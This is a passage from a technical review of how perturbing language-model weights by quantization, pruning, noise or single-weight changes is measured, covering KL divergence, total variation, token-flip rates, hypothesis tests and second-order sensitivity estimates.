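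Across the twelve runs, the standard deviation of this model's accuracy was 9.15 points on 30 harder problems, or less than three answers, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems. The text therefore varied far more than accuracy did. For the two models without long working, the standard deviation on the harder problems was under 2 points.

Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at one position where two runs diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The total variation between the two distributions is about 0.03, a quarter of perturbation A's in the example above, even though the weights were the same in both runs. Such positions are probably not typical, but searches for a perturbation's effect tend to find them.

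Low precision also produces exact ties between logits. In bfloat16, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.00 and 20.05 both become 20.00. The software then chooses the top token by an arbitrary rule. In Felicio's tests, such ties occurred at 0.15% to 6.21% of positions, depending on the model and text, and accounted for most of the flips under the smallest perturbations. Felicio therefore recomputed the final logits in 32-bit precision before analysing margins.

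Researchers who run a model themselves can keep the hardware and batch size the same for both versions, but users of hosted models can't, because the service groups their requests with other people's. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for the finding that the output's dependence on batching is a main reason hosted models vary between runs. Fully repeatable settings also tend to slow a model down. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with 32-bit weights.

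Even with repeatable settings, changing one weight can alter how a sum rounds and so reverse a tie every time the test is run. The perturbation does cause that flip, but a different batch size might cause it too. The baseline should therefore still come from running the original model under different settings, on the same text as the perturbation test.

### Testing whether two sets of texts differ

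In 2024, Rauba and colleagues turned the comparison with a noise floor into a statistical test for sampled text. They designed it mainly for changes to the prompt, such as adding "Act as a doctor" to a medical question. Their method draws k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one, then compares the answers by embedding similarity. P₀ is the distribution of similarities among the original answers, which describes the model's ordinary variation. P₁ is the distribution of similarities between the original answers and the answers to the altered prompt. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P₀ and P₁, so it compares distributions of similarity scores rather than next-token distributions.

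Because the samples are finite, the effect size is above zero even when nothing has changed, so it needs a significance test. The 2024 version obtained a p-value by shuffling the similarity scores, but these aren't independent, since each answer contributes to many scores. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, corrected this by shuffling the answers instead. The revised test pools all 2k answers, splits them at random into two groups B times, and recomputes the effect size for each split. The p-value is (1 + the number of splits with an effect at least as large as the observed effect)/(1 + B).

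The same procedure can test a weight if a researcher keeps the prompt fixed and draws the second set of answers from the perturbed model. Both papers do something similar by comparing different models with GPT-4. In the 2024 results, the test distinguished only two of eight models from GPT-4 at the 5% level, which suggests that it was not very powerful. It did not distinguish GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, from GPT-4 (p = 0.10). A test that misses this difference has little chance of detecting the effect of one weight without many more samples.

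The test's result also depends on the choice of embedding model and distance measure. In 2025, Rauba and colleagues tested eight roles in the prompt with four embedding models. With one embedding model, three roles had a significant effect, and with each of the other three, all eight did. When they varied the distance measure used to compare P₀ with P₁, two roles were significant with Jensen–Shannon divergence and all eight with energy distance. The ranking of the roles was more consistent across distance measures than their significance was, though Rauba and colleagues describe the results as fairly consistent overall. They also tried BLEU and ROUGE, older scores that count shared words and phrases, and caution that these react too strongly to small changes in wording.

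Testing many weights makes false positives more likely. The 2025 paper suggests dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the 32,448 blocks in the Muse Glimmer gate matrix described earlier, a 5% threshold becomes about 0.0000015, so each test would need around 650,000 random splits to reach it. These splits take little computation because they reuse the same answers. By the paper's formula, the stricter threshold also requires about four times as many answers per test to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect. Fifty answers per block would mean 1.6 million generated texts for a single prompt, and a weight that matters for one prompt may not matter for another.

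The test checks whether the two output distributions are identical, but almost any change to a weight alters the probabilities at least slightly. With enough samples and a sensitive enough measure, nearly every weight would show a significant effect. A better test would set a minimum effect size in advance, perhaps based on how much the original model's output varies between runs under different settings.

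Rauba and colleagues assume no access to the model's weights. Someone who alters the weights has that access and can compute token probabilities without sampling. The test is therefore most useful for measuring changes in the meaning of freely written answers, which teacher forcing can't measure.

### How large is a large KL divergence?

A KL divergence in nats or bits is hard to interpret without comparisons. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide some in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They computed the log-probability that each model gave to each of 10,000 passages averaging 972 bytes. They estimate the KL divergence between two models as half the variance, across passages, of the difference between their log-probabilities, then divide by the average passage length to get bits per byte.

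The median difference between versions of a Pythia research model saved 1,000 training steps apart was 0.067 bits per byte early in training and 0.011 late in training. Two copies of the smallest Pythia model trained from different random seeds differed by about 0.12. The median was 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version (one given further training), 0.95 between random pairs of the same model type, and 2.2 between random pairs of any type. For comparison, the text itself has an estimated entropy (inherent unpredictability) of about 0.71 bits per byte.

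The results for quantization are harder to interpret. The median was 0.44 for 8-bit copies and 0.49 for 4-bit copies, although 8-bit rounding normally changes a model much less. The 8-bit changes also pointed in nearly the same direction for models of the same type. Kishino and colleagues take this as evidence that quantization has a structured effect, but some difference in how they ran the original and quantized models could also have affected both sets of figures. Either way, 0.44 is not a reliable estimate of the typical effect of 8-bit rounding.

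The same study adds to the evidence that distance between weights is a poor guide to severity. Late in Pythia's training, the squared distance the weights had travelled grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, while KL grew much more slowly. Ten times as many steps multiplied KL by only 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the model. This may be partly because many sets of weights give the same outputs. For instance, swapping two hidden units along with all their weights moves the weights without changing the predictions.

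Figures in bits per byte aren't directly comparable with teacher-forced KL per token. At four bytes per token, 0.49 bits per byte would be about 1.4 nats per token, but Felicio's median for simple 4-bit rounding was 0.108. The methods also measure different things. A perturbation that lowered the log-probability of every passage by the same amount, however large, would add nothing to the variance that Kishino and colleagues use. Felicio's figures are the more relevant scale for experiments that compare next-token distributions. Rounding to 5 to 8 bits, and most rounding to 4 bits, gave 0.001 to 0.25 nats per token, though some 4-bit models reached 0.75. Perturbation B in the example, which averaged 0.092 nats, would have about as large an effect as typical 4-bit rounding.

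## How many changed decisions does a given divergence imply?

Studies of altered models usually report a KL divergence, but readers can't tell from a divergence of 0.05 nats how many of the model's token choices changed. Felicio measured both quantities in 802 altered copies of 19 open models to find out how they are related.

The models come from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, Phi, OLMo and Llama families and have 1 to 72 billion parameters. The study covers nine kinds of perturbation: simple rounding to between 3 and 8 bits, the quantization methods GPTQ and AWQ, three pruning methods (magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT), removal of whole layers, Gaussian noise added to the weights, and KV-cache quantization. KV-cache quantization does not change the weights; it rounds the keys and values stored for earlier tokens.

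The comparisons used teacher forcing on five sets of text: GSM8K problems, MMLU questions, a mixture of the two partly translated into Portuguese, model-written continuations of Wikipedia excerpts, and the real continuations. Copies of the same model scored on the same text have a lot in common, so Felicio bases the statistics on the 54 pairings of model and text, a much smaller sample than 802. The sample is also uneven, with the Portuguese mixture accounting for 45% of the copies and simple rounding for about a third.

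### Why flips grow as the square root of KL

A small perturbation shifts every logit a little. In the earlier example, the original model gave "red", "blue" and "green" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Raising the logit of "blue" by 0.1 narrows its gap to "red" by 0.1 nats and produces a total variation of 0.021 and a KL of 0.0011. Raising it by 0.2 narrows the gap by 0.2 nats and roughly doubles total variation, to 0.044, but quadruples KL, to 0.0043.

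KL is at its minimum, zero, when the two distributions are equal, and a smooth function near its minimum rises with the square of the distance from it. Small logit changes therefore give KL ≈ ½ Var(Δz), where Δz is the change in each token's logit and the variance uses the original model's probabilities. The margin g, here the difference in log-probability between the two leading tokens, changes linearly with the logits, by Δg = Δz₁ − Δz₂.

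The flip rate, the share of positions where the leading token changes, depends on how many positions have a margin small enough for the shift to reverse. Let ρ be the share of positions per nat of margin, measured near zero. If a perturbation narrowed every margin by a small amount s, the positions with margins below s would flip, a share ρs of the total. But about half of all shifts widen the margin instead, so the flip rate is roughly ρ × E|Δg| / 2, where E|Δg| is the average size of the shift. With ρ = 0.2 and an average shift of 0.1 nats, 1% of positions flip. Doubling the shift doubles the flips and quadruples KL, so flips grow as the square root of KL.

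The assumption that half the shifts narrow the margin held up well. In 372 copies where Felicio could check it, the median share was 50.4%. The fitted exponents averaged between 0.48 and 0.53 for the five sets of text, although 30 of 52 pairings differed reliably from 0.5. A good fit is weak evidence here, since almost any smooth rising curve will fit a dozen points. A better test leaves out one kind of perturbation at a time and predicts its flips from the curve fitted to the others. On average, every kind came within 5.5% of the prediction. Layer removal was the furthest off, and Gaussian noise was among the closest, at 0.5%.

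When KL falls, the number of changed tokens falls by a smaller percentage. Google released versions of Gemma 3 that it had trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Compared with rounding the ordinary model, rounding these versions produced 29% to 57% as much KL from the ordinary model, but 55% to 77% as many flips.

The square-root relation holds for KL divergences from about 0.001 to 0.25 nats. Above 1 nat, there are about 21% more flips than the relation predicts. At 2 bits per weight, KL reaches 8 to 18 nats and nearly every token changes, so the number of flips can't keep rising with KL.

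### Why the same KL means more flips on some texts

Under the square-root law, the flip rate is proportional to √KL, but the constant of proportionality ranged from 0.13 to 0.565 across the 54 pairings. A KL of 0.04 nats could therefore mean that 2.6% of tokens changed, or 11%. For a given model, changing only the text changed the constant by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

Most of this variation comes from averaging. A reported KL is the mean over all positions, and the square root is taken of that mean, but flips depend on the shift at each position. Suppose two texts both have a mean KL of 0.01. In the first, every position has a KL of 0.01, so √KL is 0.1 everywhere. In the second, one position in ten has a KL of 0.1 and the rest have a KL of zero, so √KL averages only 0.032. If the chance of a flip at each position is proportional to √KL, the second text has about a third as many flips as the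 first.

Felicio measures this concentration by dividing the average of √KL by the square root of the average KL. The ratio is 1 when all positions have the same divergence, and it falls as fewer positions account for more of the total. It was 0.75 on real Wikipedia text and 0.38 on GSM8K, because the model is almost certain of most tokens in a worked solution and the divergence is concentrated in a few uncertain ones. On a logarithmic scale, differences in concentration accounted for 70% of the variance in the conversion from KL to flips.

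Because the ratio depends on the kind of text, a copy with a higher KL can change fewer tokens. At the typical ratios, a copy with a KL of 0.04 on GSM8K would change about 4.4% of tokens, while a copy with a KL of 0.02 on Wikipedia text would change about 6.5%.

### Why total variation converts at a ratio near one

Total variation is first order at every position, so averaging it does not cause this problem. In the 802 copies, the flip rate divided by the mean total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A mean total variation of 0.03 therefore implies that about 3% of tokens changed. The ratio varies modestly with the text, from 1.00 on GSM8K to 1.21 on real Wikipedia text.

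The value of one can be derived in a simplified case where only two tokens compete at each position. With a margin of g, the leading token has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). A small change Δg in the margin moves p(1 − p)|Δg| of probability, which is the total variation at that position. The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of p with respect to g, so integrating it over all margins gives ½, the total rise in p from ½ at a margin of zero to 1 at a very large margin. If margins are spread evenly with density ρ, the mean total variation is therefore ρ × E|Δg| / 2, the same expression as for the flip rate.

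Real predictions differ from this case in two ways. Large margins are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the leading pair also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Both effects are stronger when the model is less certain, and they largely cancel. Felicio simulated random noise on the original models' logits, without using any measured flips, and reproduced the ratio with a median error of about 3%.

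However, the ratio holds only if shifts narrow margins about as often as they widen them. In the two-token case, a perturbation that narrowed every margin would cause twice as many flips for the same total variation, giving a ratio of 2, and one that widened every margin would cause none. The ratio is also an average over many positions, so it needn't hold at any particular position, as perturbations A and B in the earlier example show.

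### What total variation guarantees

If any perturbation changes the leading token at a position, total variation there is at least δ/2, where δ = p₁ − p₂ is the original model's margin in probability between its two most likely tokens.

To prove this, let j be the new leading token and let q be the perturbed model's probabilities, so that q_j ≥ q₁. The original gap between the first token and j is at least δ. The first token's loss (p₁ − q₁) and j's gain (q_j − p_j) must together be at least as large as this gap. Total variation equals the total probability that tokens lose, which is also the total that tokens gain, so neither the loss nor the gain can exceed it. The total variation is therefore at least δ/2. In the earlier example, the margin is 0.20, so the leading token can change only if the total variation is at least 0.10.

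For any threshold h, the flip rate over a text is at most F(h) + 2TV/h, where F(h) is the share of positions with a margin below h and TV is the mean total variation. The first term counts every position with a margin below h as a flip. A position with a margin of h or more can flip only if its total variation is at least h/2, and by Markov's inequality this is true of at most a share 2TV/h of positions.

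This limit is loose. If 8% of positions have margins below 0.2 and the mean total variation is 0.01, it allows 18% of tokens to change, whereas a ratio near one implies about 1%. The copies Felicio tested reached a median of 16% of the limit. A given divergence also implies no minimum number of changed tokens, because a perturbation can increase the model's confidence everywhere without changing any leading token.

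### Comparing figures from different reports

To see how often KL divergence would mislead a reader, Felicio took every pair of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted the pairs in which the copy with the lower divergence had more flips.

| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
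| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Within one model and text, then, KL ranks perturbations well by how many tokens they change. The error rates for different texts may seem tolerable partly because many of the pairs are easy, such as an 8-bit copy against a 3-bit copy. KL would probably misorder a larger share of the pairs that people need help with, where the two copies are about equally compressed.

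Hellinger distance would also work. It compares the square roots of the two models' probabilities and, like total variation, is first order at each position. Its conversion to flips varied by a factor of 1.54 across the pairings, compared with 1.33 for total variation and 4.0 for √KL. Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same problem as KL, and the conversion from its square root varied by a factor of 3.6.

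### Predictions made in advance

The analysis grew as results came in, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. Felicio therefore registered predictions for two more tests before generating the data.

The first test used a new kind of text, Python solutions to 256 programming tasks, written by eight of the original 19 models. For all eight, the square-root exponent and the ratio of flips to total variation stayed within their predicted ranges. The ratio was between 0.98 and 1.05. Its registered range, 0.76 to 1.29, was wide enough to be easy to meet, so the narrow spread of the results is stronger evidence than the fact that they fell within the range.

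The other three predictions were about how KL converts into flips, and each failed for at least half the models. One, that every kind of perturbation would stay within 5.5% of a shared curve, failed for all eight, with one deviation of 43%. This standard was stricter than the original finding, which concerned averages, and only 38% of the original pairings would have met it. Still, the typical deviation on code was 7.5%, about three times as large as on the earlier texts. It was 2.7% when measured against total variation instead of KL, though Felicio made that comparison after seeing the prediction fail. The main cause again appears to be concentration. Pruning half the weights spread the divergence over more tokens of code than other perturbations did, so it caused more flips than expected from its KL. KL's very low misordering rate within one text may therefore not hold for code.

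The second test used three models from outside the study, on code and three of the earlier texts. It also included compressed versions run on real low-precision software, whereas the main study only simulated the rounding. The exponent was within range in all 12 pairings of model and text, and the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of the 38 real compressed versions. But on code, Mistral-Nemo's median ratio was 0.91, below the registered minimum of 0.99, and Granite's was just below that minimum. When Felicio used one text to predict a model's flips on another, total variation gave median errors of 9.5% to 15.6%, and KL gave errors of 34% to 53%. Mistral-Nemo's 15.6% exceeded the registered limit of 10%. An 8-bit floating-point format was also due for testing, but 10 of its 12 runs produced invalid numbers.

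Speculative decoding gave a more practical check. A faster draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model keeps those before the first one it disagrees with. Across 43 pairs of models, total variation predicted the share of tokens on which the two models disagreed, with an average error of about 4%. In 20 of the pairs, the draft was a separate, smaller model instead of a compressed copy of the main one, so the ratio can hold even between models with entirely different weights.

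The same experiment showed that disagreements cluster. In all 43 pairs, treating them as independent overestimated how many proposed tokens the main model would accept. The earlier estimate that a 200-token answer has a 13% chance of staying identical when 1% of tokens flip also assumed independence, so the true chance is probably higher.

### Where the ratio breaks down

*Sirius-Tiamat*, an outside test, found clearer exceptions when it applied the same ratio to a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and chooses among named options. Rounding the weights gave a median ratio of 0.92 on items like those in the model's training data. On public benchmark questions, which were unlike that data, the ratio was 1.83. The model was near chance on these questions, and its typical margin was 0.7 nats, compared with 5.7 on familiar items. Near-ties may therefore explain the excess of flips,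 but the paper did not test this separately.

Deleting layers gave a median ratio of 0.07 on the familiar items. Removing the top six of the model's 28 layers changed 0.9% of its decisions there but made its probabilities much too even. Dividing the logits by a single temperature of about 0.24 corrected most of this, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 39.2 to 2.8 points on the test's synthetic data. A temperature can't change which option is most probable, so most of the total variation must have come from lost confidence rather than changed decisions. In Felicio's language models, by contrast, flips from layer removal stayed within about 6% of the curve for other perturbations, though only 24 copies had layers removed.

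The results of Qamar and colleagues at first seem to be an even larger exception. On CausalBench, a test of causal reasoning, a 4-bit Mistral-7B had a total variation of 0.030, but 78.5% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. A 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B had a total variation of 0.233 and no flips.

These figures are compatible with the ratio because they measure something else. Qamar and colleagues measured total variation over the whole vocabulary at one position, just after the prompt, but scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options. If one option starts with a token at 0.011 and the other with a token at 0.010, moving 0.001 of probability can reverse the answer, even though neither token is the most probable in the vocabulary. Conversely, a large shift among tokens that begin neither option leaves the answer unchanged. Qamar and colleagues also prove that adding up the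 probabilities of tokens that count as the same answer can reduce total variation but never increase it.

Their main conclusion, like Felicio's, is that total variation can distinguish copies with nearly the same accuracy. For example, two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.2% and 32.1% on MMLU, but their total variations were 0.055 and 0.221. They prefer total variation to KL for a different reason from Felicio's, which is that a few near-zero probabilities can dominate KL.

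### The same divergence, opposite changes in accuracy

A researcher can't tell from the number of changed tokens whether the model got worse. The two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B described earlier, which Felicio compared on GSM8K, both had a KL of 0.10 nats, or about 7% of tokens changed at the typical conversion for GSM8K. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, but Wanda, which considers the size of each weight's inputs as well as the weight itself, raised it by 4.8 points.

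These results come from one model on one benchmark, and a gain of 4.8 points could be partly noise. The 38-point difference between the copies is much harder to explain that way. It may depend on which tokens changed. A flip rate of 7% means about ten changed tokens in a 150-token solution, and replacing "so" with "thus" doesn't affect the answer, but one wrong digit can make it wrong. The difference may also arise because each copy had to continue from its own mistakes in the accuracy test, which teacher forcing prevents. The study doesn't establish which of these mattered more.

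Nikolić and colleagues found that among close copies of Qwen3.6, distance from the original tracked answer flips but not benchmark scores. They found the same pattern in Devstral, a programming model of which they tested 41 copies. Across all the copies, higher KL went with lower average scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the close copies, these correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant, while the correlations between KL and the number of answer flips were +0.94 and +0.55. These results fit Felicio's account, in which divergence measures how many decisions changed but not whether the changes helped.

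The lack of correlation among close copies is weaker evidence than it looks. Nikolić and colleagues chose the cut-off for a "close" copy so that the correlation below it would not be significant. As a check, they instead used all copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But restricting scores to such a narrow range also weakens any correlation. They acknowledge that with only 17 close copies of Qwen, the 95% interval runs from −0.53 to +0.54.

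Their test on individual programming problems avoids some of these difficulties. For each problem that only one of two compressed copies of Qwen solved, they checked whether that copy had the lower KL. It did in only 42% to 49% of cases, slightly worse than chance. Switching from KL to flips would probably not help, since the share of matching leading tokens predicted the close copies' average scores as poorly as KL did.

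*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of KL. Its experiments varied divergence in a controlled way in six models. Accuracy held steady while KL stayed below 0.01 nats, then fell roughly linearly as KL rose. The paper uses this linear relationship and a single benchmark measurement to calculate how much KL is acceptable for a given loss of accuracy.

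The findings are compatible if the accuracy lost at a given divergence depends on the perturbation method. When a researcher applies one method with increasing strength, accuracy eventually falls as divergence grows. The two copies of Gemma show that a divergence limit set for one pruning method could be badly wrong for another.

Token flips rise with the square root of KL, so they increase quickly at low KL, where accuracy hardly changes. If answer flips follow the same pattern, the straight line suggests that gains and losses nearly cancel at low KL, and that losses make up a growing share of flips as KL rises. Nikolić and colleagues found such a shift in their heavily compressed copies, where the share of flips from wrong to right was smaller at higher KL.

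### Single weights

Almost all of this evidence comes from perturbations that change a very large number of weights. In Felicio's study, no perturbation changed only one weight, and even the most local ones, which account for 52 of the 802 copies, rounded a whole layer.

In that case, the ratio of flips to total variation could be well above or below one. Rounding errors in millions of weights add up to something like random noise in the logits, which narrows margins about as often as it widens them. But a single weight feeds only one output of one matrix, so changing it may push the logits in much the same direction wherever its input is active.

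The size of the effects is another problem. Changing an ordinary weight will probably produce a KL far below 0.001 nats, where ties caused by 16-bit rounding account for most of the flips. Removing a super weight can raise KL above 2 nats, the upper end of the range that Felicio measured. The bound applies in both cases because its proof does not depend on how the perturbation arose. For a single weight, a researcher can therefore use total variation to rule out flips at positions with large margins, but has to count the flips that actually occur.

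## Can the effect of changing a weight be predicted without changing it?

Testing every weight of one large matrix separately would take more than a hundred million altered models. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla thought this kind of testing too laborious even for a network of about 2,600 weights, so they estimated the effects with a formula. Such a formula gives each weight a sensitivity score. The scores take little compute because a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the loss responds to each weight, covers all the weights.

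### Expanding the loss and the divergence

The loss here is the logarithm of perplexity. Changing one weight by δ changes the loss by approximately gδ + ½hδ². The gradient g is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases, and the curvature h is the rate at which the gradient changes. When several weights change, the formula becomes gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ, where g and δ have one entry per weight. The matrix H, called the Hessian, has each weight's curvature on its diagonal. Its other entries, the cross terms, measure how much changing one weight changes the gradient of another.

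The formula leaves out a remainder. *BARQ* (2026), a paper on quantization, shows that for a smooth loss the remainder is at most a constant times the cube of the size of the change. Halving the change therefore cuts this upper limit to an eighth, the curvature term to a quarter and the gradient term to a half. For very small changes, the gradient term is the largest unless the gradient is zero.

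KL divergence is at its minimum for the original model, so its expansion has no gradient term and starts with ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. The diagonal entry of F for a weight is the squared gradient of a token's log-probability, averaged over tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) also writes F in terms of the logits, which gives the earlier approximation of KL as half the variance of the logit changes.

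The expansion of the loss predicts a capability score and the expansion of the KL divergence predicts a distance, so the two can rank weights differently, as they do in a very small model.

### A model with one weight and two tokens

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the first token's logit exceeds the second's by w × x, where the weight w is 2 and the input x is 1. The first token's probability p is then 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.881. The weight's Fisher information is x²p(1 − p), or 0.105, so the estimated KL divergence from changing the weight by δ is ½ × 0.105 × δ².

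| | Lower w by 0.1 | Set w to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated KL (nats) | 0.00052 | 0.21 |
| Exact KL (nats) | 0.00054 | 0.33 |
| Exact change in loss if the first token is correct | +0.012 | +0.57 |
| Exact change in loss if the second token is correct | −0.088 | −1.43 |

The estimate is within 3% for the small change but more than a third too low for zeroing. It assumes that the Fisher information, p(1 − p), stays at 0.105, but this rises to 0.25 as the weight falls to zero and the tokens become equally likely. Zeroing changes a weight by its full size, so the local formula can fail for a large weight even if it works well for one close to zero.

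The KL is the average change in loss under the model's own probabilities, so the gradient terms cancel. On real text, they cancel only if the first token is correct 88.1% of the time. If it is correct 90% of the time, lowering the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0025, more than four times the KL. Raising the weight by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.0014, but the KL is still about 0.0005. A weight with a steep gradient can therefore rank above one with more Fisher information by predicted change in loss, but below it by predicted KL.

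### Optimal Brain Damage, magnitude and Wanda

Le Cun and colleagues defined a weight's saliency as the rise in the network's error when the weight is deleted. To estimate it, they assumed that training had brought the gradient to zero, that the curvature stayed constant and that the cross terms were negligible. Deleting a weight w changes it by δ = −w, so its estimated saliency is ½hw², where h is the curvature for that weight.

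They tested this on a network that read handwritten digits, using mean squared error as the loss. As they deleted weights in order of increasing saliency, the sum of the saliencies matched the measured rise in error for about the first 800 weights, or 30% of the total. After that, the cross terms and higher-order terms became too large to ignore. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the error much more than deleting the lowest-saliency weights first.

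"Optimal Brain Damage" used saliencies to find a whole layer that could be removed from a larger digit network. Squared error rose tenfold on the training digits and by 50% on the test digits, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. Even a perfect prediction of squared error would not have shown that accuracy would improve.

*Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, objected to ignoring the cross terms. Including them takes a very large amount of computation in a large language model, and even the diagonal of the Hessian takes a lot. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) instead uses an approximation to the Hessian that equals the Fisher information for the usual language-model loss. The formula for the change in loss becomes the same as the one for KL when the gradient term is dropped and the Fisher information F replaces the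 Hessian H. Scores of this kind therefore estimate something closer to a distance from the original model than to the rise in loss they are meant to predict.

The simplest score is magnitude, the absolute value of the weight. It gives the same ranking as ½hw² if every weight has the same curvature, and the review *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) describes roughly this condition. But magnitude doesn't account for the input. A weight of 2 with an input of 0.01 contributes 0.02 to an output, while a weight of 0.1 with an input of 1 contributes 0.1. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) also found that a large magnitude doesn't reliably identify a super weight.

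*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda, a score that multiplies a weight's magnitude by the norm of its input. The norm is the square root of the sum of the input's squares over a sample of text. For a single weight, the score equals the size of the change that zeroing it makes in the matrix's output over that sample, however large the change is. However, the score doesn't account for what later layers do with the output. In the two-token model, the score is 2 × 1, which is the logit difference that zeroing removes. It would be the same for a weight that moved the probability of an almost certain token, even though zeroing that weight would affect the predictions far less.

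Sun and colleagues compare Wanda scores only among weights that feed the same output. When they removed half the weights of the original Llama-7B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning. This supports Wanda as a pruning method, but it is weak evidence of how well the score predicts the effect of changing one weight, because half the weights were removed in each case.

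Some studies use only the gradient term, which for zeroing is −gw. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses the signed score to find weights whose removal should suppress a behaviour, and its absolute value to decide which weights to protect. The study calculates all the scores on the original model and then removes the chosen weights together, so the scores can't reflect interactions between them.

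### Predictions compared with measured effects

Random noise is an easy test for the prediction, because independent changes to the weights make the cross terms cancel on average. In 126 noise settings within the range where the square-root law holds, Felicio found that the median ratio of measured to predicted KL was 0.986, and no prediction was more than 11% off. Above 2 nats, the median ratio was 1.40.

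*Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (Orr, Ribar and Luschi, 2025) used the Fisher formula to decide how precisely to store each matrix. A matrix with four times the average Fisher information of another got one extra bit per weight, since an extra bit halves the rounding error and so quarters its square. This allocation saved up to 0.25 bits per weight.

Rounding is a harder test because the errors aren't truly random. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) compared predicted and measured KL for 8-bit and 4-bit rounding in five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its formula, ½Σg²δ², left out the cross terms and used gradients on text each model had written.

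The formula predicted relative effects well. In Qwen3-8B, shrinking all the rounding errors to an eighth of their size changed the ratio of measured to predicted KL by at most 5%. The formula also predicted that rounding weights up or down at random would produce 2.28 times as much KL as rounding to the nearest value, and the measured figure was 2.25.

Absolute predictions were less reliable. Across three samples of text written by Qwen3-8B, the measured KL ranged from 56% to 88% of the prediction, mainly because a few passages with very large gradients inflated the average prediction. Dropping the largest 5% of both predictions and measurements brought the measured KL to between 95% and 108% of the prediction. Lu and Ni chose this correction after seeing the data, but then registered a test on two more models. There, the corrected predictions and measurements agreed to within 15% for five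 of the six combinations of model and number format. Calculating the gradients in 16-bit arithmetic also caused large errors in a handful of passages in one of the three Qwen3-8B samples, which made the overall prediction about four times too high.

The failures had different causes. For 4-bit rounding of OLMo-2-7B, the rounding errors were too large for a formula that is accurate only for small changes. The measured KL was 1.35 times the prediction, but the ratio fell to 1.05 when Lu and Ni shrank the errors to an eighth of their size.

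In Qwen3-32B, full 4-bit rounding produced 5.2 times the predicted KL, and with the rounding errors scaled to a quarter of their size, the ratio was still 4.0. The prediction left out the cross terms between errors, so it missed the most damaging part of the perturbation, which was in the last layer's down matrix. Rounding errors there added up along the gradient instead of cancelling, and two of the matrix's 25,600 input columns accounted for about 91% of the excess. Rounding this matrix alone produced a KL of 196 nats per 256-token passage, about as much as the 193 nats from rounding the whole model.

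In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the predictions were less accurate for smaller weight changes. The measured KL was 4.1 times the prediction for the full change made by 8-bit rounding, and 27 times the prediction when that change was scaled to a quarter of its size. This model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. A tiny change can switch a token to a different block, and a smooth formula can't capture that jump. Running the model in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, without rounding the weights, changed 12% of the choices of block, so part of this sensitivity is not specific to weight changes.

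In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a Taylor expansion greatly underestimated how much quantization raised the loss. Rounding Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits raised its loss by 0.100, but the gradient term was only 0.0009 and their estimate of the curvature term was about 0.00006 in size. They concluded that the expansion is valid only very close to the original weights.

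The measurements instead suggest that the loss was nearly quadratic all the way to the rounded weights, and that the curvature estimate was too small by a factor of about 1,500. Moving the weights a tenth of the way to their rounded values raised the loss by 0.0010, and moving them a hundredth of the way raised it by 0.000018. Subtracting the gradient term leaves increases of 0.099 for full rounding, 0.00091 for a tenth of the way, and 0.0000092 for a hundredth. Each is about a hundred times smaller than the one before, as a quadratic formula predicts. Averaging the gradients over all the tokens in a passage before squaring them could cause such an underestimate, because the tokens' gradients largely cancel in the average.

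The gradient term matters most for small changes. In the same measurements, it made up 94% of the rise in loss when the weights moved a thousandth of the way to their rounded values, but less than 1% when they moved all the way.

Hu, Huang and colleagues propose adding up the gradients at 32 points between the original and rounded weights. This gave an estimated rise of 0.1026, compared with a measured rise of 0.1024. The method is accurate because it runs the model at the altered weights, so it can explain a change that has already been chosen but can't replace the experiment.

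A score can also rank components by the effect of removing them without accurately predicting the size of each effect. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scored components of five Pythia models by how strongly they interact with later layers, then removed a sample and measured the rise in perplexity. Within layers, the average rank correlation between score and rise in perplexity was 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward components and 0.72 to 0.86 for attention. The study chose five components per layer, spread across the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than among components with similar scores.

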